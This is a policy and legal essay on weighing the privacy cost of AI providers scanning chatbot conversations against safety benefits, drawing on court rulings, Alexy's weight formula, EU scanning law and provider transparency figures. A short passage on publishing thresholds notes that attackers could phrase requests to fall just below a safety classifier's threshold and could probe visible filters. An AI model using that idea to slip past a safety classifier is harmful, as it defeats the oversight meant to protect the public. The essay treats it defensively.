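South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, once in a shopping street in December 2017 and once at an arena in March 2018. Edward Bridges, who was there both times, sued. The first court to hear the case found that the police had struck a fair balance, noting that they had acted openly, for a limited time and in a small area. The first operation led to two arrests, and the second identified a man who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The software discarded Bridges's data almost at once, and no officer saw it.

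In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning, although the police lost because their policies left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where. Bridges's lawyer had argued that the court should count the effect on everyone who walked past. The judges replied that an impact with very little weight does not become weightier because other people share it, and that balancing "is not a mathematical one; it is an exercise which calls for judgement".

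An AI provider can cite this case to argue that scoring a conversation and discarding the score burdens each user only slightly. But it cannot ignore the number of users, because its scanning is a general policy. Bridges had challenged two specific operations, and the court accepted that for a general policy it may be right to weigh the impact on everyone affected.

We also learn little from the case about people whom the software picks out by mistake. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a youth charity, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court upheld the force's revised policy as clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants did not challenge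 the policy's proportionality, so a provider should not cite the ruling as approval of how the policy balanced benefit against harm.

Written reasons show critics what the decision-maker considered, and they can cover facts that can't be rated on a scale. But two judges can read the same list of facts and reach opposite results, and neither has to say which fact was decisive. An assessor who works for the provider has even more freedom to reach the answer that suits the provider.

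### Expected costs and benefits

An economist would put both sides into the same unit, usually money:

net benefit = (reduction in probability × size of the harm) − (number of people burdened × burden on each)

Suppose a weapons filter wrongly blocks 1,000 answers a day, and each mistake costs a user $5 in lost time. That comes to about $1.8 million a year. Suppose also that an attack would kill 10,000 people and that the assessor values each life at $10 million, which makes the harm $100 billion. The filter is then worth running if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by at least one in 55,000.

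A break-even figure like this is useful because experts may be able to say whether the true reduction is likely to be above or below it, even if they cannot estimate the reduction itself. But the figure depends on the price put on privacy. If the assessor adds a privacy cost of one cent for each of the 100 million conversations that the software scans every day, the yearly cost rises to about $367 million and the break-even reduction to about one in 270. Nobody can show that one cent is a better price than nothing or ten cents. The method also adds up tiny burdens across millions of people, which the Court of Appeal declined to do in *Bridges*.

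Comparing expected harms and benefits is most useful for choosing between two versions of the same programme. An assessor who knows that a looser threshold adds 5,300 false positives for each extra attempt caught can decide whether that is too many without putting a dollar value on a false positive or a caught attempt.

### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy's method lies between the other two. It starts from a rule he calls the law of balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) applies the rule by grading each side as light, moderate or serious. Health warnings on cigarettes, for example, interfere only lightly with a tobacco company's business, while the health risks of smoking are serious, so the warnings are clearly proportionate.

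He shows that the same grades work even when nothing can be counted. A German satirical magazine called a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court awarded the officer 12,000 marks in damages. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult, one of a series of jokes about well-known people, did moderate harm at most and so could not justify damages. The second insult humiliated him for his disability and did serious harm, so the award for it could stand.

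The full formula adds two factors to these grades:

result = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The factors on top describe the benefit, and those below describe the burden on privacy.

- **I is intensity.** For privacy, it is how heavily the programme burdens users. For the benefit, it is how much the public would lose if the provider did not run the programme. Light scores 1, moderate 2 and serious 4.
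- **W is abstract weight**, the importance of a right or interest before anyone looks at the facts. Alexy's example is that life weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. It uses the same scores.
- **R is the reliability of the evidence.** Reliable evidence scores 1, plausible evidence 1/2, and a claim that is merely not evidently false 1/4.

A result above 1 favours the programme, and a result below 1 favours privacy. In his own examples, Alexy puts the right in the numerator, so a result above 1 favours the right.

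The formula can also reveal a judgement that a court left unstated. When the German court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis, it accepted that the evidence for the ban's necessity was only plausible. If the two sides have equal abstract weight, even a serious danger to public health then scores only 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the ban could be constitutional only if it interfered with liberty no more than moderately. Many people would dispute that a criminal prohibition interferes so little.

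### Three hypothetical programmes

The examples below all give privacy an abstract weight of 2, on the view that it matters more than the freedom to do as one likes but less than life.

| Programme | Benefit | Burden on privacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filter that blocks in real time and keeps nothing | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2, passes |
| Violence filter with human review and narrow referral | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1, a tie |
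| Filter for all crime with long storage and wide referral | 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.25, fails |

**The weapons filter.** A successful attack could kill thousands, so intensity and weight both score 4 on the benefit side. The evidence gets the lowest score because no AI-assisted mass-casualty attack is publicly known and the largest laboratory trial was inconclusive on whether models help novices. The burden on users is light because software reads the text, withholds an answer if needed and stores neither, but it is certain because the software processes every conversation.

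The violence filter is meant to prevent the death or serious injury of a particular person, a harm that again scores 4 for intensity and 4 for weight. The evidence is better than for weapons, because at least one referral, in the Palm Beach stalking case, uncovered real harassment. But no provider publishes how often that happens, so the assessor can claim no more than "plausible". The burden is serious because employees read intimate conversations and police may arrive at someone's home.

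The filter for all crime would mostly catch theft, minor fraud and drug offences. These do moderate harm, mainly to property and public order, so intensity and weight each score 2. The filter would plausibly catch some offenders. Its burden is at least as heavy as the violence filter's and falls on more people for longer, but it can't score above 4, the top of the scale.

Alexy holds that a tie leaves the legislature free to adopt the measure or not. A provider running the violence filter has a weaker claim to that freedom because it is unelected. The GDPR's wording helps somewhat, since the provider's interest fails only if users' rights override it, and in a tie they do not. But the provider bears the burden of proof and chose the scores itself. It would be wiser to treat a tie as a reason to narrow the programme or get better evidence before relying on it.

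### Changing one score at a time

The table changes a single score in each row and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Weapons filter | Violence filter | All-crime filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Evidence of benefit one step stronger | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Evidence of benefit one step weaker | Already at the lowest score | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Burden on privacy moderate (2) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
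| Burden on privacy serious (4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Abstract weight of privacy 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The weapons filter passes even with the weakest evidence the scale allows, so another study of how much models help novices would not change the result unless it showed there was no danger. The provider's response to a flag matters far more. If the provider began storing blocked conversations for staff to read, the burden would rise to 4 and the programme would fail. The burden can also differ between groups of users. If the filter keeps refusing a biologist's ordinary questions, the burden on that biologist is at least moderate, which turns the pass into a tie. A provider with a very broad biology filter should therefore score it separately for biologists.

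For the violence filter, the result depends on the evidence of benefit. If police told the provider what came of each referral, and many had uncovered real plans, the evidence rating could rise to 1 and the programme would pass. If most referrals concerned fiction or angry talk, it would fail. The programme could also pass if the provider made the burden lighter, but it is hard to see how reading someone's private conversation and sending police to their door could count as moderate.

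The all-crime filter still fails under any of these changes. The assessor should score each category of crime separately. Otherwise, because "all crime" includes murder, the filter's defenders could claim a 4 for both intensity and weight, which would raise the result to 1 and use the seriousness of murder to justify searching for shoplifters. With separate scores, murder falls under the violence filter and the remaining categories still fail.

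The evidence for chilling effects is weaker than the evidence that scanning takes place. An assessor who raises the weapons filter's burden from 1 to 2 because users may avoid lawful questions should therefore lower the reliability of that claim to 1/2. The two changes cancel out, and the result stays at 2. If the provider measured a real fall in lawful questions, it would have to return the reliability to 1, and the filter's benefit would only equal its harm.

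### How courts have treated bulk automated analysis

The closest rulings concern governments that ran software over the data of people they had no reason to suspect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched university and other records for men who fitted the profile of a hidden terrorist. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court held that such screening requires a concrete danger to something as important as life or the security of the state, and that the general threat of terrorism was not enough. The formula gives a similar result. If the burden on privacy is serious and only a general threat supports the screening (1/4), the screening scores 0.5. If there is plausible evidence of a specific danger, the benefit equals the harm. Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards* also uses a court decision on data screening to test whether the formula can make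 balancing more rational.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the CJEU allowed automated analysis only where there is a genuine and serious threat to national security. This condition has much the same effect as the reliability score, because a government cannot make up for weak evidence of a threat by describing a worse one.

The CJEU took a similar approach to airline passengers in *Ligue des droits humains*. It called the interference "undeniably serious" because the surveillance was continuous, untargeted and systematic. Travel records can reveal people's relationships, finances, diet and health. As in its data-retention rulings, the court accepted a serious interference to fight terrorism and serious crime, but not crime in general. On the formula, the passenger scheme gets the same score as the violence filter, a tie between benefit and harm. That fits the judgment, which upheld the law but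 made governments apply it narrowly. For flights within the EU, for instance, they need a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat.

The rule about crime in general would prohibit the all-crime filter if a state ran it. The violence filter is closer to what the court accepted, but the court imposed conditions that no score can replace. The person who checks a match may pass it to the authorities only if it supports a reasonable suspicion, and the criteria must include facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judgment means that high false-positive rates can undermine proportionality as well as suitability. That seems right, since the court's reasons for calling the interference serious included the mistaken matches, each of which led an official to examine an innocent traveller's records.

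The court also barred self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. A provider's classifier normally stays fixed until engineers retrain it, so it may fall outside the ban. But the court also worried that nobody could explain why an opaque program had picked someone out, and that concern applies to a probe that reads a model's internal numbers. Reviewers should therefore base their decision on the conversation and give the score no weight.

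France's Constitutional Council was stricter about content, which includes everything a user types to a chatbot. Since 2015, French intelligence services have been able to use a technique known as "the algorithm". According to the Sénat, it searches phone and internet connection data for behaviour that matches set parameters. In June 2025 the council struck down a law that extended the technique from terrorism to organised crime. The Sénat says the council also ended the use of web addresses, because analysing them on a large scale could reveal the content of people's correspondence.

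These rulings cast some doubt on the weapons filter's score of 1 for its burden on privacy. The passenger scheme was worse in important ways, since a government unit received the data and could keep it for five years. *Bridges* also supports treating a scan as a light burden when the data is deleted instantly. But chats reveal more than faces or flight bookings, so an assessor in the EU should also try a score of 2, which produces a tie.

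The overall match between the formula and the courts' rulings is weak evidence for the formula, because anyone who knows the rulings can choose scores that reproduce them. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's model is only partly accurate even as a description of how the German court decides, especially when the court strikes down a statute. So an assessor has to do the balancing with or without the formula, and has to justify the result with reasons that a regulator would accept without the numbers.

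### Privacy and life share no common scale

Some philosophers and lawyers think nobody can weigh a reviewer's reading of someone's messages against a stranger's death, because the two are so different. Alexy agrees that they have no common unit, but replies that judges compare how much each matters from the shared point of view of the constitution, and that a rough scale is enough. People who disagree about whether an insult did serious harm are still arguing about the same question.

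The reply is convincing for lopsided cases. Nearly everyone would agree that a moment's delay to a chemistry question matters less than a nerve gas attack. The reply is much less convincing for the violence filter, where the benefit and the harm are both serious and the scale cannot rank one above the other. The shared point of view is also harder to find inside a company, whose managers may think first about lawsuits and bad publicity. They can take one from the rights that privacy law protects, but someone outside the company should check that they have done so.

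### Numbers can hide the judgement

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that weighing takes place "either arbitrarily or unreflectively", and the German jurist Bernhard Schlink called its results subjective. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, makes the complaint more specific by listing the powers that the method leaves with the judge, including deciding how much each right weighs. An assessor at an AI company has the same powers, and also works for an employer that would like the scanning programme to pass the test.

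Alexy answers that each number stands for a statement, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", which someone has to defend with arguments. That is a good answer if the assessor writes the arguments down, but it doesn't justify the arithmetic. *Una vez más* accepts the laws of balancing but criticises the formula's mathematics, arguing that the laws only limit discretion and do not rank outcomes.

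Every score is a power of two, so multiplying and dividing the scores amounts to counting steps up and down the scale. The benefit is one step above the harm for the weapons filter, equal to it for the violence filter, and two steps below it for the all-crime filter. A result of 2 means that the benefit is one step higher, not that it is twice as large as the harm. The formula also gives a step in evidence the same weight as a step in intensity, an assumption that an assessor may reject. If the result depends on one step, the assessor should say so and justify that step in words.

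### Some rights should not be traded

In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy also reports Habermas's objection that balancing deprives rights of their force. If a large enough benefit can always outweigh a right, nobody can rely on that right. Alexy replies that a right's resistance grows faster than the interference with it. On a finer, nine-step scale, scores double at each step, from 1 to 256, so life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub scores 256 to 1 against the state. Some interferences, such as publicly humiliating a disabled person, are so serious that hardly anything could justify them.

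"Hardly anything" still allows exceptions, and the legal theorist Ralf Poscher suggests guaranteeing a minimum of protection that no benefit can override. Alexy objects that replacing proportionality with a minimum would permit a serious interference for a trivial reason, as long as the minimum survived. This is a good argument against having only a minimum, but a legal system can have both. The EU Charter requires a measure to respect the essence of a right and to be proportionate. In the passenger case, the CJEU found the essence of privacy intact partly because the records covered only certain aspects of life and the law excluded sensitive data, but neither limit applies to chats. An assessor should therefore first ask whether a programme crosses a line that no benefit can excuse, such as giving the police a general power to search everyone's conversations, and weigh the benefit against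 the harm only if it does not.

Other critics think balancing restricts governments too much. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's argument that judges who review statutes by balancing take over decisions that belong to parliament. His argument is a reason for courts to defer to elected legislators, but not to companies.

### A scale that stops at 4

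One murder and a pandemic that kills millions both score 4 for intensity, which seems absurd. The nine-step scale appears to solve this problem, but the result can reverse depending on how the assessor uses it.

A version of the weapons filter that stores conversations for staff to read scores 0.5 on the three-step scale and fails. On the nine-step scale, mass death could score 256 and the reading of private conversations 64, the lowest of the three "serious" grades. If the other scores stay the same, the result is (256 × 4 × 1/4) ÷ (64 × 2 × 1) = 2, and the programme passes. But the assessor has greatly lengthened the harm scale without changing the evidence scale. If the evidence scale also has nine steps, down to 1/256, and the evidence for the threat is on the lowest step, the result falls to about 0.03.

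Finer scales don't settle the question. Alexy thinks that legal scales can only be crude, and that beyond nine grades nobody could understand the labels. It is better to keep a three-step scale and state in words that the possible harm is far beyond an ordinary "serious" one. The size of that harm may be a reason to look harder for evidence, or to accept a programme when the weighing ends in a tie.

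### Could a tiny chance of catastrophe justify anything?

The opposite worry is that a large enough disaster will outweigh every other consideration, as it easily can in an expected-value calculation. Suppose that reading and storing everyone's conversations does $1 billion worth of harm a year, and that the disaster would kill all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, the programme is worth running if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by one in 80 million. No experiment could detect a difference that small, so nobody could show that the surveillance was unjustified.

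Alexy's formula limits this because its scale stops at 4. With the weakest evidence, the benefit can score at most 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, while a serious burden on privacy scores 8. A barely supported risk of catastrophe can therefore justify a light burden, but at most tie with a moderate one. To justify more, the provider needs better evidence, because predicting a worse catastrophe cannot raise the score any further. The cutoff is crude, but it is consistent with the CJEU requiring a genuine threat and the German court requiring a concrete danger.

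There is a loophole, because reliability is not the same as probability. If scientists established beyond doubt that a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the evidence would score 1 for reliability. An assessor who also scored the disaster's intensity at 4 could then justify reading everyone's conversations, since 16 ÷ 8 = 2. That intensity score is too high, because by Alexy's definition intensity measures what the public would lose if the programme did not run, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is a much smaller loss than the disaster itself.

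This affects the weapons filter too. Its intensity score of 4 is based on the assumption that the low score for reliability of the evidence already reflects how unlikely an attack may be. If researchers later measured the risk and found it small, intensity might fall to 1 while reliability rose to 1, and the result would still be 2. An assessor who applied both discounts at once would get 0.5 and reject the filter. That would count the same doubt twice, since the main unknown about these attacks is how likely they are. But treating the two discounts as the same doubt is a judgement, and the filter passes only if that judgement is right.

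Scanning also creates small risks of disaster. A future government could use a large store of flagged conversations to find and persecute its opponents. This may be very unlikely in a given country, but an assessor who counts the remote catastrophes that scanning might prevent also has to count the ones it might cause.

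## Recording the decision, auditing it and reopening it

A scanning programme with a sound aim can still be unlawful if nobody has written down the rules that staff must follow. South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* case on that ground, even though the force had struck a fair balance. The judges also faulted its impact assessment for not addressing the risks created by the missing rules, and found that the force had never checked its software for racial or sex bias.

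The European Court of Human Rights took the same approach in *Big Brother Watch*. It accepted that a state may intercept messages in bulk, but found that Britain's system violated the right to privacy because no independent body authorised the warrants and the applications for them did not list the categories of search terms. Judges treat safeguards as part of proportionality because safeguards limit how serious the interference can become. If no rule limits who may open a conversation, an assessor has to assume that anyone at the company might do so.

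The European Parliament and Council of the EU reason in a similar way. Their *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the renewed law on scanning messages for child sexual abuse, relies on "a series of safeguards" to keep the scanning within what is necessary. It does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations, but an AI provider could borrow most of its conditions. The requirement that software scanning text be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" would be very hard to meet, because a classifier that judges whether someone is planning an attack has to process what the conversation is about.

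### The written record

The table lists the parts an assessor should expect and gives sample entries for the hypothetical provider, which wants its staff to read conversations that its weapons filter flags.

| Part | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Software scores 100 million conversations a day. Staff read the 1,000 or so that pass both stages. The provider stores all conversations for 30 days. |
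| Aim | Protect the public from biological attack by finding people who split a weapons project over many sessions. |
| Evidence | About 0.85% of flags are real. Linking stored conversations uncovered three split projects last year. |
| Alternatives rejected | Real-time blocking without storage would have missed those three projects. Storage for 14 days would have missed one. |
| Balance | Three projects a year, against about 365,000 harmless conversations that staff read and 3 billion in storage. The privacy officer objected. |
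| Safeguards | Staff delete cleared conversations within a week. An outside auditor checks a sample of decisions. |
| Next review | 1 June 2027. Storage and human review end on 1 July unless the board renews them. |

A reader who disagrees with this provider's decision can see exactly which part they dispute. The record should also name the people who decided, and the provider should keep old versions so that nobody can rewrite the reasons after an attack or a lawsuit.

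In the EU, much of this belongs in a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one before a company processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, such as handling sensitive data on a large scale. Scanning conversations on a major chatbot will normally qualify. In the assessment, the company must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and set out measures against them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult its regulator before it starts.

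An Article 35 assessment concentrates on risks to users, so a provider could complete one with little evidence that its scanning catches anything. The article also doesn't expressly require the provider to list the alternatives it rejected or to publish the assessment. A provider should therefore add those alternatives and evidence of the scanning's benefit, and publish a summary.

The message-scanning law is stricter because it requires an assessment and a consultation with the regulator for each technology. But it gives companies that were already using a tool eight months to complete the consultation, if they begin within one month and cooperate. Some tools can therefore scan private messages until about the end of March 2027 without a completed consultation.

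### Notice and appeal

Users need to know which categories the provider looks for and what a reviewer has to find before closing an account or calling the police. The message-scanning law requires "clear, prominent and comprehensible" information about the scanning, including the logic behind it and the possibility of a police report. When a company removes content or blocks an account, it must also tell the user how to complain to the company, a regulator and a court.

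People whose conversations a reviewer reads and clears never learn that anyone looked, so they don't know to complain. At the hypothetical provider, there are about 1,000 of them a day. A provider could tell them once the review is over, unless doing so would tip off someone it is still investigating. Some would find the message alarming, but that is a poor reason not to tell them.

Appeals should go to a person who did not make the original decision. Under the GDPR, people can generally demand human intervention when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them, and losing an account full of work could qualify. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" notify users of a decision with its reasons and "may" reassess it on appeal, with no promise that a person will decide. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead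 to action. The warning is aimed at plainly unfounded complaints, but it could deter people who already fear trouble.

Anthropic's users appeal a ban through a form they open from the banned account. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, consumers banned under its usage policy can still log in to export their data. This safeguard takes little effort and prevents much of the harm of a mistaken ban.

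An outside appeals body would be better still. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about social media, sided with users in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal to an outside body, so the figure doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, but it does show that outsiders would reverse many disputed decisions that internal review leaves in place.

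### Staff access and separate storage

Reviewers should start with the flagged passage and get a second person's approval before opening the rest of a user's history. The provider should log every access and have someone outside the review team check for conversations that staff opened without a flag.

An AI provider also needs to keep safety data in a separate store that its advertising and model-training teams cannot use. If flagged conversations become useful training material, the company gains a commercial reason to flag more of them. The message-scanning law is a good model for this rule. It lets companies store suspected material for at most 12 months and only for listed purposes, such as reporting it, blocking the account, handling an appeal or creating a digital fingerprint of confirmed abuse images. Advertising and model training are not on the list. A provider that wants to improve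 its classifier with flagged text should treat that as a separate purpose and use a small sample.

### Does publishing thresholds help attackers?

A provider may object that people will evade any rule they can read. Someone who knows that naming a target triggers a police report can leave out the name. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows how it works. But they can rely on a secret key, and a classifier has no equivalent. An attacker who knows exactly how a classifier scores text can look for wording that falls just below the threshold.

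That is a good reason to keep the numerical threshold and the classifier's instructions secret, but not the categories, the facts that reviewers look for or the error rates. If a provider says "We report users who intend serious violence and have taken concrete steps towards it", honest users know what would get them reported, and attackers learn little they couldn't have guessed. Anthropic has published the design and flag rate of its weapons classifiers, which are still hard to defeat.

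Secrecy also protects hidden flags, which only alert a reviewer, more than filters that visibly block requests. Attackers can find a filter's limits by trying different wordings, but they get no feedback from a hidden flag. The provider can therefore keep more detail about hidden flags confidential if it shows the full rules to a regulator and an auditor.

### What providers publish now

The table compares the half-yearly figures on the companies' main transparency pages, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

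| January–June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | Not given | Not given |
| Conversations opened by staff | Not given | Not given |
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | Not given |
| Appeals | 398,000 | Not given |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 42,000 | Not given |
| Voluntary referrals to police | Not given | Not given |
| Classifier error rates | Not given | Not given |
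| Child-safety reports to the US national centre | 15,079 | 126,597 |

Anthropic reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year, when it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The share of banned users who appealed stayed at about 3.5%, so a higher appeal rate doesn't explain the rise. The bans may have become less accurate, or the reviewers more lenient.

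These totals include every kind of violation, even use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how well the misuse classifiers work. The number of mistaken bans is also very uncertain. It is at least 42,000 if every reversal corrected a mistake, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish separate reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The reports are hard to compare. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT as a whole and explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall within the Act.

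A provider should publish every figure in the table for each category of misuse, along with what police found after its referrals. The number of conversations that staff opened would be the easiest figure to add, because a company that logs access already has it. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, urges policymakers to require figures on how often providers access conversation histories.

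### What an outside auditor should test

A random sample of bans doesn't have to be large. If 40 of 400 were mistaken, the error rate is about 10%, give or take three percentage points.

Random sampling does not work for measuring missed misuse. An auditor who read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no misuse could conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations involve it. Ruling out a rate above one in 10 million would mean reading some 30 million conversations, which would itself be an enormous intrusion. The auditor should plant test conversations instead. If the system flags 285 out of 300, its recall on that kind of test is about 95%.

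The auditor also needs the access log, the threshold settings and the record of any periods when the classifiers were off. Trail of Bits' review of WhatsApp's private AI chat shows that an outside firm can examine a sensitive system before launch and publish its findings. The review tested whether Meta could read the conversations, but not whether the filters flagged the right ones.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the extra duties, which include an independent audit at least once a year. OpenAI must also assess risks to fundamental rights, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations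 under DSA*. An auditor could treat mistaken flags of user conversations as one of those risks. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, so it is uncertain how far the audit will cover scanning for weapons or violence.

### What happened when the EU's scanning law expired

An end date is meant to make someone justify a measure again. The EU's 2021 message-scanning law had one, and its history in 2026 shows that the effect of an end date depends heavily on what happens if nobody agrees on whether to renew the measure.

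On 26 March the European Parliament rejected an extension of the law by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. According to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), Parliament had been willing to extend the law until August 2027 with a narrower scope, but talks with the member states failed. The law expired on 3 April.

The member states then sent back a new law with essentially the same rules. Rejecting it at this second reading required 360 votes, a majority of the whole Parliament, so the July vote of 314 to 276 for rejection was not enough, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). Almost the same number of members opposed the scanning in March and in July, but they lost in July because disagreement now led to renewal instead of expiry. A provider's record should therefore state which parts of the scanning stop if nobody renews them.

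Parliament secured one change, the exclusion of end-to-end encrypted messages. A ban on scanning for grooming failed despite a vote of 346 to 254 in favour. The new law took effect on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028 (not 8 April, as Telecompaper reported).

An end date protects users only if someone turns the system off or a regulator enforces it. The exemption's expiry did not stop the scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue, although a Commission spokesperson said that companies were no longer permitted to, according to heise online's *Chat control*. *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning* (Tar, 2026) reported that lawyers called this a legal "gray area". The new law did not settle the matter, because it restored the exemption "without retroactive effect" (European Commission, *Communication from the Commission to the European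 Parliament*, 2026).

The lapse also revealed little about what scanning achieves, because four of the largest companies kept scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety* warns that reports fell by 58% in 18 weeks, but that was during an earlier gap, beginning in 2020, when Facebook did stop scanning. The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* puts the loss in 2026 at up to 55,000 reports a day. That is about 21 times the 2024 daily average of reports concerning the EU, so the figure can't be right unless reporting had grown enormously.

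The new law again leaves too little time between the review of its proportionality and its expiry. The Commission's next report is due around the end of January 2028, 18 months after the law took effect and only nine weeks before it expires. The last renewal took seven months. A provider should have its evidence ready well before the deadline, or the people deciding will again have to choose without it. The provider should also avoid letting all its measures expire together. If a review is late, storage and human review can stop while real-time blocking of weapons instructions continues.

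### When to reopen the test

The GDPR requires a company to review its impact assessment when the risk changes. Such a change should also reopen the proportionality test before the scheduled review.

| Event | Example | Where to restart |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | A weapons filter starts flagging drug questions, or its flags become training data | Legitimate aim |
| New model ability | A model can now carry out attacks that its predecessor could not, or a freely available rival catches up | Evidence for the threat, then suitability |
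| Longer storage or wider access | Flags stay for two years instead of one, or contractors join the review team | Necessity |
| New legal duty or ruling | A statute requires detection of suicidal thoughts, or a temporary exemption expires | Choice of legal test |
| Higher error rate | Reversed appeals rise from 3% to 11% | Suitability, then balancing |

The provider should set the figures that trigger a review in advance. Otherwise managers can always describe a rise in errors as temporary.

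### Signs of a test done badly

- The aim is "safety", or one paragraph covers blocking, bans, storage and police reports.
- The record is dated after the scanning began.
- The only evidence of success is the number of bans.
- The assessor calls the classifier "99% accurate" without giving its precision, recall or the base rate.
- The assessor rejects alternatives as "less effective" without saying by how much, or compares the scanning only with doing nothing.
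- The error rate comes entirely from successful appeals.
- The safeguards are plans, with no date or person responsible.
- The assessor counts unlikely disasters that scanning might prevent but ignores a leak or a hostile government.
- Each renewal repeats the previous text, and no review has ever led the provider to narrow anything.
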